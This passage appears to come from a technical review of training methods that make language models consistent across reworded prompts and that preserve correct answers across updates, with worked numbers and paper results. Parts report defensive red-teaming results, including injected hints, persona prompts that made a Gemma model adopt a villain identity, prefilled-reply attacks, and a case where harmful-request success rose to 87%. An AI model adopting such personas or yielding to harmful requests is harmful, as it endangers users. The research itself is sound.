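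A developer can avoid this by measuring the candidate reference before committing to it. If the alignment stage raises harm, the instruction-tuned model from before that stage may be the better reference. On Llama, that would have meant starting at 0.553 instead of 0.786, although the experiments don't show whether the filter could have kept it at that level.

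## Training for the same answer to reworded prompts

The gradient filter compares a fine-tuned model with its reference on the same prompts. A model can pass that comparison and still answer 12 to one wording of the discount question and 68 to another. Consistency training addresses this by rewarding a model for giving equivalent outputs to related inputs. It often reduces disagreement, but most methods set no limit on how much may remain, and the simplest version can ruin the model's accuracy.

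### How much the wording still matters

The largest measured effects date from 2024. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites work from that year in which changes to separators, capital letters and spacing changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another 2024 study, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart.

Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. Sadrieh fine-tuned two Llama models from 2024 and two Qwen3 models from 2025, then tested them on 11 datasets outside the training data. Each dataset had 5 to 15 templates, which are fixed wordings with a slot for the question. The score measured how closely a generated answer matched the correct one. Across the training methods, the average gap between the best and worst template was 28.7 points for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 21.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter one,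 or 57% and 34% of their average scores.

A developer can't solve this by finding the best template, because the best template differs from question to question. Suppose two templates each get five of ten questions right, but not the same five. Their averages are equal, but some questions are answered correctly with only one of the templates. Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst template on individual questions with the gap between their averages over a whole dataset. On average, 54% of the per-question gap didn't show up in the dataset averages.

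The problem also affects specialised models. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested MedGemma-4B, Google's 2025 model for medical text and images. When they reworded 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, the model's answer changed on 23, or 14.6%. That is close to the 14.1% reported earlier for DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions. These results don't show how sensitive the largest models of 2026 are to rewording.

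### A model that answered "Yes" to everything

The most direct training method penalises any difference between a model's answers to two wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan began with this approach. Let p be MedGemma's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for one wording, and p′ its probabilities for the other. Their consistency loss is

½ · [ KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p) ].

Trained on this loss alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Accuracy fell to chance during the first pass through the data. The loss had nearly reached its minimum, because it penalises only differences between the two answers, and there are none when every answer is the same.

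Pres and colleagues include an ordinary training loss in their formulas to rule out such solutions. Sadanandan and Behzadan did the same by adding an accuracy term,

−log p(correct answer) − log p′(correct answer),

with a fixed weight of 1. Suppose the correct answer is "No" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 under both wordings. The consistency loss is zero, but the accuracy term is 9.2. If the model instead gives "No" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the consistency loss rises to 0.04 and the accuracy term falls to 0.33. The second model is slightly less consistent but has a much lower total loss.

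With the combined loss, the number of questions with changed answers fell from 23 to 7 (4.4% of the questions). The average difference in the log-odds of "Yes" between the two wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On PadChest, a Spanish X-ray dataset not used for training, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

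The main results compare this model only with the untrained one. Training on correct answers to both wordings might have produced much of the improvement without the consistency term in the loss. The accuracy term's weight of 1 came from informal trials, where a higher weight reduced the gain in consistency and a lower one risked a partial return to constant answers.

### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

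Another way to prevent constant answers is to fix the target before training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from 2024, does this in three steps:

1. The original model answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. The developer adds something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I think it's B".
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the stored answer to the altered prompt.

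If the stored answers include both "Yes" and "No", a model that always says "Yes" won't match many of them. The developer doesn't need to know which answers are correct. But training also teaches the model to repeat, on altered prompts, the original model's mistakes and any bad behaviour in its answers to the clean prompts.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied BCT to prompts that draw a model into playing a character. When a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model read 32 harmless biographical facts about a tyrant or fictional villain, it took on that identity 93% of the time, and its answers to questions about power and human life averaged 11 out of 100 for safety. The researchers trained it on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, using its own answers to the same questions without those facts as targets, and mixed in 200 general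 examples to protect its other abilities. After training, it never took on an identity, even for the 43 characters absent from the training data, and its safety score was 100.

The test used new characters, but all four of its questions were among the 19 used for training, so the result doesn't show that the defence extends to other questions. BCT also stopped the model from playing harmless characters such as Marie Curie, which some users might want it to do.

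### Matching activations and attention

BCT trains only on the model's answers. Other methods try to make the model process the clean and altered prompts the same way. In each layer of a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result for each token. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running set of numbers that passes from layer to layer.

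Activation consistency training (ACT), from 2025, penalises the squared difference between the residual streams for the clean and altered prompts. Gautam and colleagues add two related methods. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the numbers inside the MLP. If h is the list of numbers for a token in the clean prompt and h̃ the list for the same token in the altered prompt, the loss is

1 − (h̃ · h) / (‖h̃‖ ‖h‖).

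This is the cosine distance, which depends on the directions of the two lists but not their size. If h is (1, 0) and h̃ is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.4. If h̃ is (2, 0), the loss is zero.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each part of the attention mechanism divides its weight among earlier tokens. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. For weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.10, and the maximum is about 0.69.

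Both new methods train a LoRA adapter on the attention weights. They switch the adapter off while the model processes the clean prompt, so the original model supplies a fixed target. They then switch it back on for the altered prompt and adjust it to reduce the difference from that target.

Across five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, AttCT reduced the effect of hints such as "I think it's B" to 1.9% of its original level on held-out tests, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did better than BCT, but ACT was best on a separate test built from MMLU questions. Gautam and colleagues report that general ability stayed within 0.02% of the original on samples of two benchmarks. That would be one question in 5,000, so they may have meant 0.02 as a fraction, or 2 percentage points.

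One of their comparisons suggests that the scale of the loss matters a lot. On Gemma-3-4B, cosine distance reduced the effect of hints by 87%, but scaling each list to length 1 and penalising the squared difference reduced it by only 33%. They attribute the weaker result to the scaling, which removes information about size, but cosine distance ignores size too. For lists of length 1, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the same models should minimise both losses. The difference in results probably comes from how strongly each loss affected the updates.

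Matching internal states is harder when the whole question is reworded. MLPCT and AttCT align the tokens that the two prompts share, which is easy when the altered prompt contains the original question. But "What is 15% of 80?" and the coat question share little beyond the numbers. Gautam and colleagues did not test such paraphrases, so their results show resistance only to added text.

The position of the added text matters too. Some attacks put words such as "Yes, absolutely" at the start of the model's reply. Tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so these words don't change how the model processes the user's prompt, and the internal methods have no difference to correct in the prompt. BCT can train the reply itself, and in these tests it removed the attack's effect completely.

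Training for consistency on one kind of prompt can also harm behaviour on another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B with BCT to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. Its average frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%. They suggest that the model had learnt to keep engaging under pressure, even with dangerous requests it should refuse.

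### Voting across wordings

A clean prompt is a natural reference when someone has added a misleading hint to it. Between two ordinary wordings, there may be no reason to trust one more than the other. Flip-Flop Consistency, which Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, takes a vote instead. For each question:

1. The model scores every answer option under each wording, and the best option receives that wording's vote.
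2. If more than half of the wordings choose the same option, it becomes the target. Otherwise, training skips the question.
3. Training raises the probability of the target under every wording.
4. Two further losses pull the less confident and dissenting wordings toward the most confident majority voters, and bring those voters closer together.

If a model favours answer A for seven of ten wordings of a prompt and B for the other three, training teaches it to answer A to all ten. The method doesn't check answers against a known correct one, so it relies on the majority usually being right. The published equations do not fix the vote at its starting value, so the majority can change during training.

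Hejabi and colleagues measure agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings receive the same answer. With a seven-to-three split, it is 53%. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets and compared their method with swarm distillation, an older method that pulls all the wordings toward their average. The averages over the datasets were:

| Version | Agreement (%) | F1 score (0–100, higher is better) |
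|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.9 | 47.5 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5 | 48.9 |
| Majority answer as target, no further losses | 78.5 | 55.9 |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | 78.5 | 56.5 |

Nearly all of the gain came from training on the majority answer. The additional loss terms raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.6 points but did not raise average agreement. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method also raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

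Voting helped less when the model was weak at the task. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised Qwen's agreement from 85.0% to 87.0%, but its F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Llama's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, while its F1 score fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

In tests on four datasets, Hejabi and colleagues found that training on some templates also generally raised agreement on templates they had held out, and that using more training templates usually raised it further. They tested only classification tasks with a short list of possible answers, where counting votes is easy.

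### Combining updates from different wordings

Sadrieh's methods train on the correct answer under every wording and change how the resulting gradients are combined, without using a consistency loss. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients for different templates mostly pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. But for 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs, so averaging them cancelled part of the update.

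PROMPT-TIES resolves these conflicts one parameter at a time. Suppose a parameter's gradients under three wordings are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. Ordinary training averages them to 0.2. PROMPT-TIES first sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each wording's gradient to zero. If none of these three is set to zero, the method drops the negative one, because their sum is positive, and averages the other two to get 0.4. PROMPT-DARE works the same way but removes entries at random and scales up the rest.

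On the two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, these methods roughly halved the variation between wordings on questions that the model could answer under at least one template. They also produced the best average scores of any method on the smaller Qwen model, but lowered the Llama model's accuracy somewhat. The gap between the best and worst templates over a whole dataset hardly changed. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, these methods no longer had an advantage over the others.

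Greater consistency didn't always mean better answers here either. Sadrieh picked six questions on which ordinary mixed-template training gave especially variable answers. PROMPT-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The thesis also tests two methods that add a weighted consistency term to ordinary training. One of them, PPCL, penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions for different wordings. It had the best scores on Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. On the Llama models it produced very similar output distributions for familiar tasks and templates, but this advantage disappeared on new ones.

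CoIN trains a model to have similar internal states for two wordings of the same question and dissimilar states for different questions. The published version compares the states after the model has read the correct answer. Sadrieh moved the comparison to the end of the prompt, before the answer, because similarity at that point correlated with better performance across methods. The change made the internal states for different wordings much easier to group by question, but it didn't make the answers more consistent, and it lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 4.4 points. Developers who want consistent answers therefore have to measure that consistency directly, even when training works on internal states.

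Sadrieh also compared several ways of arranging the templates during ordinary training. Shuffling all the examples and templates together raised the average score most on three of the four models, but it did little to make answers to individual questions more consistent. A rise in average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has become less sensitive to wording.

### A constraint with a tolerance of zero

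Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, do write paraphrase consistency as a constraint. They train classifiers to judge whether a document supports a claim. To make paraphrases, they translate the text into French and back. With ŷ for the prediction on the original text, ŷ′ for the prediction on the paraphrase and y for the correct label, the problem is

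minimise CE(y, ŷ), subject to Jeffreys(ŷ, ŷ′) ≤ ε₁ and CE(y, ŷ′) ≤ ε₂.

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for penalizing wrong or uncertain predictions. Jeffreys is the same symmetric KL measure that Sadanandan and Behzadan used. The second constraint requires the model to give the paraphrase a label that is correct and matches the label for the original prompt.

The training algorithm is a standard primal-dual method, so a multiplier can fall only when the measured value is below its tolerance. Lin and colleagues set both tolerances to zero, and neither the Jeffreys divergence nor the cross-entropy can be negative, so the multipliers can never fall. The cross-entropy reaches zero only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1, so in practice the method applies a soft penalty whose weight keeps growing until training stops.

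With their multiplier step size of 0.001, an average divergence of 0.1 would add 0.0001 to the multiplier at each step, or 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The multiplier's final value depends on how long training runs and on its starting value, which they draw at random. A positive tolerance would let the multiplier fall once the average divergence dropped below that tolerance. It would also allow for translations that change the meaning, which is the reason they give for having tolerances.

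With this method, a classifier built on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than current chatbots, reached an average F1 score of 79.7 over 11 tasks. FactCG, an earlier detector built on the same model, scored 77.1. Lin and colleagues don't report how often predictions on the original and the paraphrase agreed, or how far the trained classifier was from meeting either constraint. The results therefore show better detection but don't show that the method enforced consistency.

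They also tested fixed weights, which scored 77.3. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a constraint with a penalty, but Lin and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights. The weights may have been a poor choice, since the fixed version scored below both versions that kept only one constraint (77.4 and 78.4).

### How much each method enforces

None of these methods enforces a limit on disagreement between wordings:

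| Method | What training compares | Target | Role of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss alone, on MedGemma | Answer probabilities for two wordings | None, as both can move | Sole objective |
| Combined loss, on MedGemma | Answer probabilities for two wordings | Correct answer | Soft penalty |
| BCT | Answers to clean and altered prompts | Stored clean answer | Sole objective |
| ACT | Residual streams | Residual stream for the clean prompt | Sole objective |
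| MLPCT and AttCT | MLP states or attention weights | Original model's states on the clean prompt | Sole objective |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | Answers to all wordings | Majority answer | Sole objective |
| PPCL and CoIN | Output distributions or internal states | Correct answer | Soft penalty |
| PROMPT-TIES and PROMPT-DARE | Gradients for different wordings | Correct answer | No consistency term |
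| Lin and colleagues' method | Predictions on original and paraphrase | Correct label | Constraint in form, growing penalty in practice |

"Sole objective" here means that training has no separate task loss. Developers can still mix in general examples, as Gautam and colleagues did for the character prompts.

### What a hard version would need

A hard constraint on paraphrase stability requires a set of paraphrases. A faulty paraphrase is a nuisance in ordinary training, but under a hard constraint it can force the model to give a wrong answer. Sadrieh removed several faulty templates by hand. One asked what kind of thing a question was looking for and expected the reply "other location" for "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", a label that can't be inferred from the prompt. The developer also needs to hold some wordings out of training, because PPCL's consistency did not carry over to new tasks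 and templates.

The next choice is how to measure agreement, because the same model could meet a 10% limit on disagreement under one measure and exceed it under another. Suppose nine of ten wordings of a question receive the answer 12 and the tenth receives 68. Two wordings chosen at random agree 80% of the time. If the reference wording is one of the nine, 89% of the other wordings match it, but if it is the tenth, none do. If all ten answers must match, the question fails.

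The measure should use answers the model generates. Sadrieh also scored models by which of several supplied answers they gave the highest probability, and differences between templates shrank. A model can rank the right option first under every wording and still write different answers without the options.

The threshold has to come with a condition on accuracy, because the model that always said "Yes" would meet any limit on disagreement, including zero. One possible specification is

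maximise J, subject to

share of questions with conflicting answers ≤ ε,

accuracy ≥ reference accuracy − δ.

The second condition should apply to the answers under all wordings, so that a model can't pass by being right only on the original. With ε at 5% and δ at 2 percentage points, MedGemma after training would be just inside both limits, with 4.4% of answers changed and a loss of 1.9 points. A test of 158 questions is too small to confirm this, since the true rate of changed answers could plausibly be as high as 9%.

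Last, the developer needs a rule for enforcing the limits. A primal-dual method could adjust one multiplier for each condition, provided that ε is positive and some model can meet both limits with some margin. A switching rule could train for the new task while the model is within the limits and use the combined loss, not the consistency loss alone, whenever disagreement is too high. With either rule, the developer still needs to check the released model on held-out wordings.

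None of these studies compares such a constraint with a well-tuned penalty. Lin and colleagues tested one fixed-weight version, and Sadanandan and Behzadan chose their weight informally. Sadrieh tried four weights for PPCL, but only on the smallest Llama model, and then used the same weight for all four models. A fair comparison would use the same paraphrases and losses for both approaches, try a range of penalty weights, and compare accuracy among the models that meet the same limit on disagreement.

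## Keeping correct answers when a model is updated

A model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question can still get it wrong where the previous version got it right. Researchers call this a negative flip. Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 85:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 73 | 7 | 80 |
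| Old model wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by 5 points, but 7 of the 80 answers that used to be correct are now wrong. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would get about 12 of those 80 wrong, so 7 is fewer than expected by chance. Constraint-rectified training also lowered accuracy on some problems while average accuracy held steady.

The 7 flips give a negative flip rate of 7% (7/100) over all questions, or 8.75% (7/80) over the questions that the old model got right. The two rates differ much more when the old model is weak. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares two versions of Mistral-7B on 5,000 mathematics problems. The newer version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the older one got right, although overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Those 248 problems are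 55% of the ones the older version got right but only about 5% of the whole test, so the update would pass a 10% limit on the rate over all problems and fail the same limit on the rate over formerly correct answers. The second rate is the better basis for a promise to existing users, because it measures the share of previously correct answers that the update breaks.

### From zero flips to a fixed penalty

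The idea came from image classification. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied it to language classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One classifier judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. When they retrained it with a different random seed, its accuracy stayed at 86.03%, but its answers to 4.17% of the test examples went from right to wrong.

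Xie and colleagues began with a hard constraint:

minimise the task loss, subject to negative flip rate = 0.

They then relaxed it to allow a flip rate of up to C. Because a count of flips gives no useful gradient, they used KL(old ‖ new) as a surrogate. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation. The final objective was

minimise task loss − α · (C − KL(old ‖ new)),

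where α is a fixed weight. The threshold C only shifts this objective by a constant, so the result is an ordinary soft penalty.

Across seven tasks, distillation lowered the average flip rate from 4.31% to 2.99% when only the random seed changed, and from 4.57% to 2.91% when a larger BERT replaced the original. A majority vote among five new models lowered the rates to 1.90% and 3.63%. These five models were trained without information about the old model, which suggests that many flips came from random differences between training runs. Neither method came close to the zero flips that the original constraint required.

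Xie and colleagues built tests of particular language patterns and averaged the results over five seeds. Distillation cut the average flip rate on these tests from 38% to 20%, but raised it from 12% to 41% on questions that differed only in "he" and "she". This increase may be noise, because the results varied so much between seeds. Still, a limit on the overall flip rate would allow such an increase.

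### Interpolation and MUSCLE

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, swapped the objective and the constraint. They minimised flips while keeping accuracy close to that of a normally updated model. Their method fine-tunes the old model on the enlarged dataset, then mixes the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = α · old weights + (1 − α) · new weights.

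At α = 1 the mixture is the old model, which has no flips. In all but one of the experiments, some α above zero matched the accuracy of the normal update with fewer flips, up to three times fewer. A developer with a flip limit could instead test several values of α and keep the most accurate mixture that meets the limit. At least one mixture always meets it, because the old model does. However, both models must have the same architecture, and the experiments covered only text classification.

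Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the idea to generated text. They considered a company that has fine-tuned a small adapter for some task and has to retrain it when the underlying language model changes. MUSCLE starts from the retrained adapter and trains it further on the same task data. At each token of a training answer, it does one of two things:

- If the adapted model's most likely token is wrong, training pulls its probabilities toward the old model's.
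- If the token is right, training pulls them toward the new model's.

MUSCLE pulls the new model toward the old one even where both are wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users learn to work around familiar mistakes, so a different mistake can be worse than the same one. A developer who wants to correct the old model's errors may disagree.

In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, MUSCLE reduced flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. A more accurate model has fewer opportunities to flip, but this doesn't explain the whole reduction in flips, since errors fell by 24% and flips by 41%.

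MUSCLE did little when the old model was much weaker than the new one. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, MUSCLE reduced the flip rate only from 2.01% to 1.97% and lowered accuracy by 3 points. On HellaSwag, it slightly increased flips in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. The MUSCLE loss sets no limit on flips, so training does not correct such failures.

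### How FlipGuard works

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to training on human preferences, where there is often no single correct answer. In *FlipGuard*, they count a flip when a judge prefers the old model's response to the new model's. They describe the method as "constrained optimization" in the paper's title.

FlipGuard first checks each training example for a likely flip. With PPO, it compares the reward scores of the two models' responses, and the check is positive if the old response scores higher by more than a small margin ε. With DPO, which doesn't generate responses during training, it calculates d, the fall in the log-probability of the dataset's preferred response from the old model to the new one, and the check is positive if d is above ε. Entesari and Fazlyab later limited the same quantity on safe answers. The loss is then

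alignment loss + γ · 1{likely flip} · KL(old ‖ new),

where the middle factor is 1 after a positive check and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues simplify the last term by treating the old model's probability of the target response as 1, which turns the KL divergence into ordinary supervised training on that response. With PPO, the target after a positive check is the old model's own response. With DPO, it is the preferred response in the dataset, which the old model might rarely have written. The DPO version therefore restores the probability of a good answer, and not necessarily the old behaviour.

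Because the 0-or-1 factor has no useful gradient, each DPO update is the same as it would be under a penalty of γ · max(d − ε, 0). The following invented cases use ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01:

| Fall in log-probability, d | Share of the old probability left | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 122% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

FlipGuard is a conditional penalty with a fixed weight. The weight is the same whether the preferred response has lost a quarter of its probability or nearly all of it. It also doesn't grow if the check stays positive for the rest of training, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. FlipGuard's threshold, ε, determines when the penalty applies to a single example, but no part of the loss sets an acceptable share of flips.

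The weight also needed adjusting for different datasets. Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 on two datasets and 0.005 on a third. On CVALUES, a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility, DPO damaged the model so quickly that they raised the weight to 1.

### FlipGuard against plain distillation

Zhu and colleagues compared FlipGuard with a version that leaves out the check and applies the extra term to every example. They call this version knowledge distillation. The comparison isolates the effect of the check. For Mistral 7B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of ranked responses, the results were:

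| Training | Flips, GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | Wins, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Flips, Llama 3 70B as judge (%) | Flips, reward model as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.1 | 55.9 |
| DPO with distillation | 32.2 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 46.3 |
| DPO with FlipGuard | 31.9 | 45.9 | 20.6 | 46.7 |

A win means that the judge preferred the new response, and the remaining cases are ties. According to GPT-4 Turbo, plain DPO made more responses worse than better, while DPO with FlipGuard improved more than it made worse. But GPT-4 Turbo judged only 100 responses per dataset, so each of its figures has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The difference between 31.9% and 32.2% is less than one response, and the 4.4-point difference in wins could also be due to chance.

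The better evidence for the check comes from evaluations in which Llama 3 judged up to 1,000 responses per dataset. In these evaluations, FlipGuard had fewer flips than distillation in all eight combinations of dataset and training method, by 0.9 to 9.2 points, but there was only one training run for each combination.

Even so, the new response lost to the old one on nearly a third of the UltraFeedback prompts that GPT-4 Turbo judged. This model would have exceeded a limit of 5%, or even 25%, on such losses. On CVALUES, where the weight was 100 times larger, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments still showed flips on 28.0% of prompts after DPO with FlipGuard. Some of these losses may be sampling noise, and comparing the old model with itself would show how low a limit could reasonably be.

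The penalty also only partly preserved accuracy on tasks outside the preference data. After DPO on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. With FlipGuard, it fell to 24.7%, which is 15 points below the starting model and about the same as with distillation (24.0%).

### Work since 2024

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects correct answers in a narrower setting, where classifiers have to learn new categories. It preserves the model's margins on old categories, meaning the gap between the right category's score and the next highest, so that a slight shift in scores is less likely to change the answer. According to the paper, this can make the model learn the new categories poorly.

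*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the constrained form that Xie and colleagues proposed, for a model that answers questions about images and should decline the unanswerable ones. The method keeps one answer model and lets the system either give that model's answer or abstain, so the system can lose a correct answer only by abstaining. A threshold controls when it abstains, and the method calibrates that threshold on held-out images according to how many originally correct answers are lost. This is closer to enforcing a limit than MUSCLE or FlipGuard, because it measures the losses directly and adjusts a single number. However, it works only because the update adds just the option to abstain, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change every answer.

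### Predicting which answers will flip

If developers could tell in advance which answers an update would break, they could protect those answers and let the others change. Sheng and Lu tested how well this works on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest was Qwen3-8B from April 2025, with its reasoning mode off. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

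They considered signals of two kinds. Some describe one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as the KL divergence between their outputs or likelihood drift, the change in the probability of a fixed answer. Each test had three steps:

1. Both versions answered every question under greedy decoding, and the researchers kept the questions that the old version got right.
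2. A simple statistical model learnt to predict flips from the new version's confidence alone.
3. They added another signal and measured whether predictions improved on questions held out from fitting.

They measured how often each signal gave a randomly chosen flip a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, where guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On the harder mathematics test it scored only 0.57 to 0.68, and adding likelihood drift on the new version's answer raised the score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates. Comparisons between versions also helped most often on code, although some of the code tests had as few as 10 flips. No signal was best on every test, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

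The old model's low confidence predicted flips well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with scores of 0.44 to 0.64. How hard the old model found a question therefore does not fully explain the flips.

Predicting which correct answers an update had broken also became harder without an answer key. When Sheng and Lu included questions that the old model had got wrong, the new version's confidence dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence may mean that the update broke a correct answer, but it may also mean that neither version can answer the question.

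Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, choosing those questions by confidence recovered 40% of the flips on GSM8K. The best result for a comparison between versions came in the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, where the method recovered 5 of 17 flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three problems. In another case, the old model's errors cancelled out the recovered answers. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so these figures are probably optimistic.

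### Choosing the examples to constrain

These results come from ordinary model releases, so they may not carry over exactly to fine-tuning. They suggest that a developer shouldn't choose the protected examples by difficulty alone, because on programming tasks that would miss many of the flips. Where an answer key exists, the developer can run the old model once, keep every question it got right, and check the new model on all of them instead of predicting which answers will flip.

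Some of those correct answers may not be worth preserving. On GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test where the models scored little better than guessing, between 29% and 47% of the old models' correct answers became wrong after the update. Many were probably lucky guesses, and a constraint that preserved them would limit how the new model could change without any benefit. Asking the old model the same question several times with the options in a different order would identify most of them.

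Concentrating training on examples where the new model is currently behind also seems to help. Xie and colleagues compared several choices on the sentence-matching task, again changing only the random seed. Flips fell from 4.17% to 3.92% when the penalty covered every example the old model got right, to 2.94% when it covered all training examples, and to 1.72% when it covered only those where the old model gave the correct label a higher probability than the new one did. The test had only about 400 examples, so the gap between 2.94% and 1.72% is about five of them. But Echterhoff and colleagues found a similar pattern, with flips falling by 34% when they followed the old model where the adapted model was wrong, compared with 20% when they followed it wherever the old model was right.

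A likely reason is that KL divergence penalises improvements as well as losses. A penalty that applies only when the new model does worse than the old one avoids this problem.

FlipGuard's DPO check follows this principle, but it may not be a reliable warning. It looks for a fall in the probability of a fixed response, which is similar to the likelihood drift that Sheng and Lu measured on the old model's answers. Adding that drift to the new version's confidence changed the prediction score by between −0.046 and +0.019 on GSM8K, and between −0.024 and +0.035 on the harder mathematics test. The two measures aren't identical, since FlipGuard uses the dataset's preferred response, but a developer who wants to limit flips should count them in generated answers.

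Reinforcement learning can limit such a count directly. The primal-dual method described earlier for a 4% limit on changed answers would also work here if the developer scored only the questions that the old model got right and counted each wrong answer as a violation. Setting a separate limit for each type of question would stop the flips from concentrating in one type, as they may have done with "he" and "she". It would also be less likely than a limit on every question to create requirements that no model can meet.

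## Testing whether the limit holds after training

Suppose a developer uses a primal-dual method to keep negative flips below 5%, and the finished model has lost 4% of the old correct answers on the protected questions. The developer also wants to promise something about the other questions users will ask. Training enforced the limit only on the protected questions, so the model may lose more than 5% of the old correct answers on the others.

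### Why the rate can be higher on new prompts

A model can violate the limit and still pass a test by chance. If it fails on 7% of all prompts, it will fail on five or fewer in about 29% of random samples of 100 prompts, and so appear to meet a 5% limit. This would happen even if none of the sampled prompts had been used in training.

Training on the sample also biases the measurement, because the model can overfit to those prompts. A multiplier stops rising once the training prompts meet the limit, even if the model has memorised the answers rather than learnt a general rule. Hounie and colleagues found a few large violations on test examples after applying a limit to every training example. New prompts from the same source reveal such failures if the developer keeps them out of training.

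A failure rate measured on test prompts doesn't show what happens when users send prompts of a different kind. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hostile ones. If 1% of the test prompts are hostile, the overall failure rate is 0.3%. If the hostile share rises to 10% after release, the failure rate rises to 2.1%, although the model hasn't changed. Methods that don't change the weights have the same problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes setting the multiplier on a small set of calibration prompts, and notes that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones users send.

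Trained behaviour sometimes carries over to new situations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models' behaviour outside the training domains, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. However, an average improvement on benchmarks doesn't establish that a failure rate is below a chosen limit.

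### How many prompts a claim needs

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it gets through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough prompts to bring this chance down to 5%:

| Claim | Prompts needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Under 5% failures | 59 |
| Under 1% failures | 299 |
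| Under 0.1% failures | 2,995 |

A model that fails on 5% of prompts has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes roughly 3/p prompts with no failures, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many prompts.

The 95% means that a model at or over the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a model that passes is 95% likely to be within the limit.

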